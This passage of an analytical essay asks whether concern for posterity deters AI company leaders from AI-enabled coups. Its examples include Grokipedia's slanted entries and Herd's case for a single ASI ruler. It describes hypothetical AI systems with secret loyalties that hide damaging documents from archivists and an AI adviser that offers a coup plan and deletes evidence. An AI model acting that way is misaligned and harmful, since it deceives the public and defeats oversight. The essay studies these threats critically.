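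Grokipedia's entry on Musk left out some embarrassing facts. DW's *How unbiased is Elon Musk's Grokipedia really?* (2025) noted at the launch that the entry was much longer than Wikipedia's but did not mention Musk's hand gesture at a rally that January, which many people saw as a Nazi salute. Dezső's *Elon Musk's latest move* reports that it also omitted his maternal grandfather, who openly held racist and anti-democratic views. Wikipedia's article on Musk mentions the grandfather, but his views are described only in a separate article. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a new batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding that the files had never mentioned Musk. The new batch mentioned him several times, though this is not evidence of wrongdoing.

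We can't infer from this that Musk ordered the omissions. Grok's instructions, its training or chance could each have produced them, and outsiders can't tell which did. Some evidence also weighs against simple favouritism. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's version read as if it had a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans, but also for about half of the Democrats. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left and the most conservative ones' further right. Republicans' biographies showed no extra bias in races where Musk's political fund had spent money.

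Grokipedia's treatment of an attempt to keep power is more worrying. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming that he had lost the 2020 election. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch* (2025) reported that Grokipedia's entry played down Trump's part in inciting the violence and mentioned "widespread claims of voting irregularities", although courts and election officials had found no evidence for them.

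*The Guardian* asked Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, to test the encyclopedia. Dezső reports that its entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, repeated falsehoods Speer had spread, even though a prize-winning biography had corrected them in 2017. Evans thought the problem was that Grok gave chatroom comments the same weight as serious scholarship.

After Germany's defeat, Albert Speer spent twenty years in prison, and he controlled no schools or archives. Once released, he wrote bestselling memoirs and gave many interviews, presenting himself as an expert administrator who had known little about the Nazi regime's crimes. If an AI system is influenced by how often people repeat a claim, a disgraced man can improve his reputation just by spreading a flattering story widely. A usurper who controlled a country's media could spread one much more widely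 than Speer did.

Grokipedia is still a poor tool for controlling anyone's reputation. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair found 32 errors in the article about him, and a second article that mixed up his life with a dead baseball manager's. He conceded that Grok was good at finding obscure details. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that the whole encyclopedia had apparently stopped changing on 24 April 2026. It began accepting changes again in late September, and IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a redesigned version on 1 October.

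DiResta and Robertson also found that Grokipedia's own log of changes was unreliable. After what looks like a mass rewrite in March, the log showed many suggestions as rejected that it had previously shown as accepted, even where the article still contained the new text. They attributed this to a technical fault, and could detect the change only because researchers at Columbia University had saved the earlier log. They also compared about 480 articles with copies in the Wayback Machine, an independent archive of web pages, to check that the text had stopped changing.

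Musk also wants the encyclopedia to last. When it launched, he wrote that he would place copies etched in a stable oxide in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars. Open Source For You reports that he later planned to rename it Encyclopedia Galactica once it is good enough and to send out copies etched in stone. He promised that "This time, it will not be lost," a reference to the ancient Library of Alexandria. A stone copy of the launch version would preserve its account of Speer and its omissions about Musk. Nobody could correct that copy, but its owner couldn't quietly revise it either, so later readers could compare it with other sources. It would mislead them badly only if those sources had disappeared.

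### How AI could protect a usurper

For now, Grokipedia has many competitors. Dezső cites the philosopher Carolina Flores, who thinks Grokipedia probably won't mislead the general public because people who dislike Musk's politics won't rely on it. If a usurper controlled the only AI system available in his country, people who distrusted him couldn't switch to another. That system could write the history, teach it and control which documents researchers saw. It could also give an admiring account to a loyal student and a mildly critical one to a sceptic. Taizong's editors slanted the record in the same way for every reader, and Sima Guang could compare it with other books four centuries later. Historians would have much less to compare if each answer appeared only once, on one person's screen.

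Secret loyalties would make the slant harder to notice. An archive's AI system could fail to find a damaging letter, and the archivist would assume none existed. Forbidden texts have usually survived because someone kept a copy, as the daughter of Cremutius Cordus did with his histories, and replacing clerks with machines would leave fewer people to do so. Suppose 200 people handle the papers about a coup and each has a 2% chance of keeping a copy. If they act independently, the chance that nobody keeps one is about 2% (0.98^200). If AI systems loyal to the ruler replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 82% (0.98^10).

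The usurper would still have to worry about his successors, unless he could achieve lock-in, in which a regime or its values become so stable that later generations can't change them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would make this technically possible, perhaps for millions of years or longer.

One argument is that past regimes changed partly because their leaders died and the next generation wanted something else, whereas AI systems need not die. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places, use error correction to stop the copies from changing, and fill every important position with AI systems that pursue those goals. If people later disagreed about what the founder had meant, the institution could restart an early copy of the system and ask it. The institution would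 also need enough economic and military power to prevent outsiders from overthrowing it.

In the earlier example, each new ruler had a 20% chance of exposing the founder, and the official story had an 11% chance of surviving ten successions. If lock-in reduced the chance of exposure to 1% each time, the story's chance of survival would rise to 90% (0.99^10). If there were no successions, no successor could denounce the founder as Khrushchev denounced Stalin in his speech. The legacy argument depends on future judges, who might never exist or might hold only the opinions that the usurper had chosen for them.

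Lock-in requires technology that does not exist yet, and a usurper would have to dominate or outlast every rival state. He might also take little pleasure in praise from admirers he had designed, because, as Hobbes noticed, people want praise from those whose judgement they value. But plenty of rulers have enjoyed applause they knew was compulsory, and a leader who only wanted to avoid disgrace wouldn't need to enjoy the praise, as long as nobody was free to condemn him.

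### How AI could expose him

An AI-enabled coup would probably leave far more evidence than the ambush at the Xuanwu Gate. To give an AI system a secret loyalty, somebody has to prepare training examples, use a company's computers and save the finished model. Each step normally creates records, and the model itself is evidence as long as a copy exists. Developers can't yet check a model's goals reliably, but later investigators would have better tools and plenty of time. The plotters would probably also send messages and ask AI systems for advice, and those conversations might remain on a server.

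Courts can bring such evidence out. Greg Brockman never meant to publish his notes about OpenAI, but a lawsuit made them public within nine years. But that court was judging a company, in a country where judges could still make powerful people answer questions. A usurper who wins can close the courts and wipe the servers he controls, though he would find it harder to reach a backup in another country or a former engineer's phone.

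Rival AI systems would be harder still to suppress. Once a company lets people download a model, it can't recall the copies, and the usurper couldn't edit one that someone had saved before his takeover. That copy would contain nothing about the takeover, but people could still use it to learn what the constitution had said, how elections used to work and what he had promised. Competition between companies also provides an indirect check, because researchers can put the same question to all their models and publish the differences, as Buyl and colleagues did. Ownership doesn't always determine a model's answers. Grok-3-mini, made by Musk's company, stayed closest to the scholarly accounts when Ortu and colleagues asked neutral questions.

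AI could also help historians use the records that survive. Waight and her colleagues used computers to trace half a million newspaper articles, more than a person could read, back to scripts from the Chinese government. Similar methods could search a whole archive for contradictions of the kind that made historians doubt Taizong's account of his brothers. In 2023, contestants in a public competition called the Vesuvius Challenge used machine learning to read parts of a scroll that the eruption of AD 79 had turned to charcoal, without unrolling it. The scroll's owner could not have foreseen this method, and a usurper who deletes files today likewise can't be sure what later investigators will be able to recover.

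A would-be dictator might also face a much larger audience. If AI makes humanity richer and helps it last, the future people who judge him may vastly outnumber everyone alive now. With cheap AI researchers, even an obscure question about him could get a lifetime's worth of study. It is unclear whether this would frighten him. Hobbes thought the pleasure of fame comes from imagining it, and few people can imagine a trillion readers more vividly than a billion. Distant audiences can also be indifferent, as students around the world seem to be about Genghis Khan.

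Most of these safeguards depend on somebody remaining outside the usurper's control. AI makes a record that survives in a foreign country, a rival company or a private collection more useful than any smuggled manuscript. But a usurper who controls everyone can use his own AI systems to search for hidden copies just as efficiently, which will leave historians with nothing to analyse.

### What this does to the model

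The earlier model can show how much these changes matter. As before, the prize B is 100, the ordinary cost of failure F is 50, the reward for restraint R is 10, and the chance f of condemnation after a failure is 0.9. AI raises p, the chance of success, and may raise or lower s, the chance that posterity condemns a successful usurper. The table gives the threshold that L, the weight a leader gives to condemnation, must exceed for him to hold back.

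| Chance of condemnation after success (s) | L needed at even odds (p = 0.5) | L needed at good odds (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 417 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 119 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 83 |

The top right figure is based on the value of the attempt without any concern for reputation, which is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, or 75 more than R. The overall chance of condemnation is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Since 75 ÷ 0.18 is about 417, a leader would have to mind condemnation more than four times as much as he wanted power for it to deter him.

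Better odds of success weaken the deterrent more than control of the record does. If s stays at 0.6, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the L needed to deter a man from seizing power by six, from 20 to 119. Control of the record makes only a modest difference at even odds, because a man who fails doesn't control any records. It matters much more when p is 0.9, where lowering s from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the L needed by three and a half.

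Suppose that AI improves the evidence, and that the original 0.6 was the product of an 80% chance that people would learn what happened and a 75% chance that they would then condemn it and be free to say so. Perfect evidence would raise s only to 0.75, because people can know the facts and still not condemn them, as Park Chung-hee's reputation shows. At p = 0.9, the L needed would fall from 119 to 98, still nearly as much as the leader values power. Even certain condemnation would lower it only to 76.

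Evidence deters a coup much more when it makes the coup likely to fail than when it comes out only after the coup has succeeded. If the same logs let colleagues discover the plan while they can still stop it, p falls too. At p = 0.7 and s = 0.75, the L needed is about 57. Much of that improvement comes from the ordinary risk of failure and prison, not from concern for reputation. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values.

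All these probabilities are the leader's own estimates when he decides. The head of an AI company might be unusually confident that he could control the record, because he has seen how quickly engineers can change what a model says. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI admitted a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic, though he might also remember that outsiders noticed. Nobody can tell him whether historians in 500 years will have superb tools or live under a regime he founded, so he can easily believe whichever suits him.

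People who want to deter a potential usurper would need to make it obvious to him beforehand that evidence of his actions would survive. For instance, they could keep copies of an AI company's logs with several independent bodies in different countries and tell the company's executives that the copies exist. A hidden archive might ruin a usurper's reputation a century later, but it can't deter him if he doesn't know about it.

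## Can the wish to be remembered well push an AI company leader towards seizing power?

According to the legacy argument, concern for reputation deters leaders from seizing power. But Augustus, Bolívar and Napoleon all cared intensely about how posterity would see them, and all three took more power than the rules allowed. Their concern may have been too weak to stop them, or it may have been part of what drove them, because ruling a country is one of the surest ways to be remembered. Two American politicians worried about this second possibility long before AI.

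### Lincoln's towering genius

In January 1838 Abraham Lincoln, a 28-year-old member of the Illinois legislature, spoke to a debating society in Springfield about how American political institutions could last. Mobs had been hanging and burning people around the country. House Divided, a Dickinson College website, notes that a pro-slavery mob had recently murdered the newspaper editor Elijah Lovejoy near Alton, in the same state. Lincoln thought the danger to the United States was that citizens would stop caring about a government that failed to protect them, and that an ambitious man would then overthrow it. He did not think any foreign army could conquer the country.

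Lincoln, in *Report of Address Before the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield, Illinois*, explains this man's motive by comparing him with the founders, who had staked their names on showing that a people could govern themselves. If they succeeded, rivers and mountains would be named after them, and if they failed, they would be called fools and fanatics for a while and then forgotten. So for fifty years, anyone who wanted fame had a reason to make the republic succeed. By 1838 it had succeeded, and Lincoln says "This field of glory is harvested," meaning that other people had already taken the credit.

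Lincoln thought most able politicians would be content with a seat in Congress or the presidency, but an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon would not, because "Towering genius disdains a beaten path." Such a man would have distinction "whether at the expense of emancipating slaves, or enslaving freemen". He would be as willing to win it by doing good as by doing harm, perhaps more willing, but if he found nothing left to build, he would start pulling down.

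The genius Lincoln describes mainly wants to be remembered for something large and cares less about whether people approve, so condemnation might bother him less than obscurity. Machiavelli's advice to live like Scipio would not appeal to him, since Scipio served a republic that other people had built.

Lincoln's only evidence is three famous names, and his own career counts against his argument. He became as famous as any of the founders by preserving what they had built and ending slavery, so they had not used up the opportunities for fame. AI company leaders have such opportunities too. Someone whose systems cured cancer could expect lasting fame without seizing power. The worry would return if several companies built similar systems at about the same time, or if people credited the machines with the discoveries, because a chief executive might then be remembered as just one of several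 rich people who had owned the right computers.

Lincoln wanted the public to be united, intelligent and attached to the laws so that it could defeat the genius, and he did not suggest reasoning with him. An AI-enabled coup is dangerous because it might not need the public's cooperation.

### Hamilton on leaders who have to leave

Alexander Hamilton thought the danger was greatest when a leader could see his time running out. In *Federalist No. 72*, written in March 1788, he opposed barring presidents from re-election. Adair used a remark from this essay, that love of fame is the ruling passion of the noblest minds, to explain the founders' public spirit, but the remark is less comforting in context. In the full text, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Federalist 72*, Hamilton says that love of fame would lead a man to start long and difficult projects for the public good if he expected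 to finish them. If he knew he had to leave first, the same desire would discourage him, because he would be leaving the work and his reputation to people who might be incompetent or "unfriendly to the task".

Hamilton expected worse from an ambitious president, who would know that no amount of good conduct could keep him in office. Such a president would be "much more violently tempted" to try to prolong his power, whatever the personal risk, than if he could stay on by doing his duty. Hamilton also doubted that it would help the public peace to have half a dozen former presidents wandering about "like discontented ghosts".

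American experience gives this prediction little support. Since 1951 the Constitution has barred presidents from winning a third election, and none of the five who have finished a second term since then tried to stay in office by force. But none of them had much chance of succeeding, so we can't infer from their cases what a president with a good chance would do.

The head of an AI company has no fixed term, but he can easily imagine losing his position. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. A government might also take over a company whose systems had become too powerful to leave in private hands. This last fear motivates the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's fictional takeover. He founded his company hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate, but comes to expect that officials will nationalise it, regulate it out of existence or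 misuse its systems. He wants the best possible future for humankind and also likes being in control, and for both reasons he concludes that the government must not push him aside. The project cites Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

This is fiction, so it shows only that the motive is easy to imagine. The motive closely resembles the one Hamilton described, in which a leader's work is unfinished and the people about to take it over seem unfriendly. If the motive is realistic, a government that announces long in advance that it plans to take control may give the company's leader a reason to seize power and time to do it. Hamilton's remedy was to let a president earn more time in office by behaving well. That doesn't transfer easily to a company, because the public can't vote out a chief executive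 who behaves badly.

### When caring more makes a seizure more likely

The model used so far has no place for the glory that Lincoln's genius wants, because posterity can affect a usurper only by condemning him. Suppose instead that later generations either condemn a successful usurper or praise him, and that praise pleases the leader as much as condemnation hurts. If he succeeds, he can expect L × (1 − s) in praise and L × s in condemnation. If he fails, he gets no praise and the usual chance f of condemnation. His concern for reputation then changes the value of an attempt by

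L[p(1 − 2s) − (1 − p)f]

Caring more about his reputation makes a leader less likely to seize power when the bracket is negative, as the legacy argument assumes, and more likely when it is positive. The table gives the bracket's value, with f at 0.9 as before.

| Chance of condemnation after success (s) | Even odds (p = 0.5) | Good odds (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.63 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
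| 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.27 |

If the odds of success are even, concern for reputation deters the leader in all three cases, mainly because failure would probably disgrace him. If the odds are good, it pushes him towards seizing power whenever he puts s below 0.45.

A leader with little interest in power for its own sake might have a B of only 10. If he cares nothing for his reputation, he values an attempt at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is less than the 10 he gets by holding back. If he instead has an L of 50 and an s of 0.3, his hope of praise adds 0.27 × 50 = 13.5. That raises the value of an attempt to 17.5, so he tries to seize power only because he wants to be remembered well.

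The result depends on how much the leader values praise. If praise is worth half as much to him as condemnation hurts, s must be below about 0.27 for the effect to reverse at good odds. A leader with a high L might also value praise for restraint more, which would raise R, but he gets that praise only if people know what he gave up.

### Zuckerberg on Augustus

This requires a leader to have a low estimate of s, and at least one head of a leading AI company has spoken warmly of a successful usurper. History News Network's *What history could tell Mark Zuckerberg* quotes what Mark Zuckerberg told Evan Osnos about Augustus in 2018 for a *New Yorker* profile: "Basically, through a really harsh approach, he established two hundred years of world peace." According to Business Insider, he admitted that this peace "didn't come for free, and he had to do certain things". Zuckerberg and his wife named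 their second daughter August and spent their honeymoon in Rome, where he took so many pictures of the emperor's statues that she joked there had been three people on the trip.

None of this shows that Zuckerberg wants to rule anyone. Many harmless people admire Augustus, and someone secretly planning to copy him would have good reason not to discuss him with a reporter. Zuckerberg was also talking about world peace as a goal that people still have, and he could admire that result without wanting to repeat Augustus's methods. He has since argued that AI would be dangerous if a single company or government controlled it.

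The remarks are better evidence of how posterity judges a usurper. Zuckerberg is part of the posterity whose approval Augustus wanted, and he judged Augustus by results. He knew that the approach had been harsh and treated the harshness as a trade-off for peace. He also gave Augustus credit for more peace than there was. Augustus spent much of his reign conquering new territory, and Romans were fighting a civil war over the throne again in AD 69, 55 years after he died. An ambitious person could reasonably conclude that a usurper may get credit even for things he didn't achieve.

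Osnos told Fresh Air's *The Central Question Behind Facebook* (2018) that Zuckerberg, "in his own conception of his place in history", believed that no change happens painlessly. Zuckerberg and the people around him felt that Facebook's size and success had vindicated them, and that the company would never have grown so large if they had given in to critics at every step. Axios' *Zuckerberg strains to corral his baby* (2018) quotes Osnos as saying that the company's leaders held a core belief that even if people criticised their decisions, "they would eventually come around".

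For years they were right, because users complained about privacy but kept signing on. Someone who has spent his whole career watching critics give in might expect later generations to do the same, and so estimate s to be very low. But this is a journalist's reading of how executives thought about a website, and Axios adds that by 2018 the critics were no longer giving in. Users' tolerance of changes they dislike is also weak evidence of how people would judge the end of their democracy.

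### Saving the world from somebody else

A leader who admires no usurper may still talk himself into becoming one because he fears that somebody else will seize power first. This fear came up in 2017, when OpenAI's founders were deciding how much control Elon Musk should have. The AI Futures Project quotes an email that came out in Musk's lawsuit, in which Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. Sutskever acknowledged Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and said that he and his colleagues shared it. He told Musk that it was therefore a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...".

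Sutskever thought that nobody should have the option of becoming a dictator, however good their intentions. He did not accuse Musk of wanting to be one. He was also negotiating, and would have lost influence if Musk had won, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his motives. By OpenAI's account, Musk had wanted full control. A founder who is frightened of Hassabis could see full control as a precaution, while his partners worry that he could become a dictator himself.

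This fear changes the model by making restraint less attractive. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will take over if he doesn't, and that living under the rival would be worth −60 to him. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 60 = −25, instead of 10. In the original example with even odds and no praise for usurpers, L has to be about 67 before he holds back, up from 20. (This leaves out the chance that the rival takes over after a failed attempt.)

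Fear of a rival also gives a chief executive a reason to expect gratitude for seizing power. Napoleon claimed that his coup only forestalled someone else's, and writers praised Brutus for killing a tyrant. A chief executive who believed that a rival was about to enslave the world could sincerely think of his own seizure as a rescue. Outsiders can't yet reliably tell what goals a company's AI systems have, so both men would have trouble checking their suspicions, and each man's preparations to defend himself would look to the other like preparations for a coup.

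In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, to his credit, counts AI companies among the groups that might use AI to take power. He concedes that this is awkward for the head of one to say, and asks for more scrutiny of how they are governed. But a leader who believes that other AI companies are dangerous has a reason to keep his own ahead of them, so we can't tell from such statements whether the belief will push him towards seizing power or away from it.

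### Small steps with good reasons

The discussion so far has assumed that a leader at some point asks himself whether to seize power, but Tom Davidson doubts that he would ask until very late. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, Davidson describes someone who already has considerable power, wants to achieve more with AI, and repeatedly tries to double his power because each increase helps with the next project. If he began with 1% of the power he needed to control a country, he would have 64% after six doublings and more than enough after the seventh.

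By then, Davidson suggests, the leader and his friends may think that the government is doing terrible damage. His AI adviser tells him that it has an almost foolproof plan for seizing power and could protect him if the plan fails, for example by deleting the evidence. Davidson finds it psychologically plausible that someone who already had so much power would take this extra step. The leader might not need to use violence, because if an automated army would obey him, he could insist on getting his way and his opponents would know that he could force them.

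Wiblin added that people could tell themselves throughout that they were countering threats and using AI for wonderful things. This story would also help a group work together, because no member would think of himself as helping one man to seize power. Davidson agreed, and said that coup plotters have often built trust by taking small steps together, each a little less legitimate than the last. At an AI company, an early step might be failing to report an impressive new capability when the company's obligations are ambiguous.

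Their example from business is Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Many engineers and managers must have known. Wiblin supposed that the cheating had developed gradually, since nobody would propose it outright in a meeting, but he admitted he didn't know the details. So the case is good evidence that ordinary employees will cooperate in serious wrongdoing, but weaker evidence about how it starts.

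If Davidson is right, a leader could care a great deal about his legacy without ever considering how his actions as a whole would affect it. He would judge each new contract or change to his company's rules separately, and no historian would condemn him for any one of them. By the time he could see the pattern, he might have things to hide. Concern for his reputation could then push him to seek more power, because with enough of it he could stop an investigation that would disgrace him.

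Roman law forbade Caesar to lead an army across the Rubicon, a small river in northern Italy, so he knew that he was starting a civil war when he crossed it. Some AI-enabled coups would also involve a clear step, since somebody has to tell an AI system to be secretly loyal. But a leader can still avoid admitting to himself what he is doing. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive gives the order and puts off deciding whether to use the power it will bring him.

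### A hero for eternity

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Seth Herd, 2026) suggests that it might not be so bad if one person ended up in charge with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. Herd accepts that power has usually gone with cruelty but blames insecurity and ignorance. Past rulers had rivals who might torture and kill them. They relied on flatterers for information and on other people's labour for wealth, and many of the deaths under dictators came from badly managed famines. Herd argues that a ruler with an ASI would be safe, could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.

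Herd thinks this kind of security would gradually make an ordinary person better. He predicts with 90–99% confidence that the outcome would be good or very good if one powerful person gained control of an ASI and kept it for as long as they liked. One reason is that he thinks most people would choose to be remembered for ever as heroes if heroism and villainy were equally easy.

If Herd is right, concern for legacy would improve what a ruler did with power, as it seems to have done for Emperor Taizong, but it would not stop him from taking it. It might even encourage him, because a leader who believed the essay could expect future generations to be grateful. Herd doesn't recommend a coup. He would prefer to slow AI development, and he thinks a single ruler is less dangerous than letting many people have AI that can invent new weapons, but an ambitious reader might give those qualifications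 little thought.

One reader replied that the evidence amounted to "wishful thinking" and that Herd was in effect claiming "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that ordinary bad people hurt others whenever it brings them a little profit or pleasure, so it is no comfort that most tyrants weren't sadists. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else, and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism. He is probably right that greed would cause less suffering. But people also hurt each other over revenge, religion and status, and status would still be scarce even if AI made everyone rich.

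Selection is a bigger problem. Herd thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, but a usurper has already been willing to use force or deceit to rule others. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that many of the ways power becomes concentrated have bad selection effects. Even without counting these effects, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, far more than one, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. This estimate considers only the value of representing different moral views.

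Herd's claim about heroes also depends on whose opinion the ruler cares about. King Leopold II gave Belgium parks and grand buildings while his agents in the Congo used terror to make people collect rubber. He could want to be a hero to Belgians without caring what the Congolese thought of him.

Another reader asked whether a ruler who was physically safe would still worry about what people thought and try to control their opinions. Herd thought the easiest way to win people's approval would be to give them what they wanted, but he conceded that the ruler could have his ASI make everyone think highly of him. That concession undermines the claim about heroes, because a ruler who can order people's admiration can behave like a villain and still have a hero's reputation.

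A ruler might not notice that he had become a tyrant. Herd expects him to hear himself called a tyrant and a buffoon, and to ask his ASI whether the critics have a point. Herd thinks the ASI would flatter him only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving the order. In a footnote, though, Herd admits that leaders tend to collect flatterers and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits may lead a ruler to ask for flattery. Herd also says that his guesses are unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as high as 90–99%. Even if the true figure were 95%, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of an irreversible bad outcome.

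### Living with the verdict

Herd's talk of being a hero for eternity may be literal. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story hopes that AI will bring immortality. A real leader who expected to live for centuries couldn't dismiss history's judgement, as George W. Bush did, by saying that we'll all be dead. He would expect to meet the people who judged him, including those not yet born, so he would have a reason to care about their judgement even if he cared nothing about what happened after his death.

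A longer life doesn't necessarily make deterrence stronger. It would also give the leader longer to enjoy power if he won and longer to spend in prison if he lost. If it multiplied every quantity in the model by ten, his decision would be the same. He would have more to fear only if he expected the disgrace to outlast the power. Chun Doo-hwan lived for more than thirty years after leaving office, in a country that mostly despised him. A usurper who fell from power at 90 and lived to 500 would have to endure that for centuries, and the obvious way to avoid it would be never to give up power.
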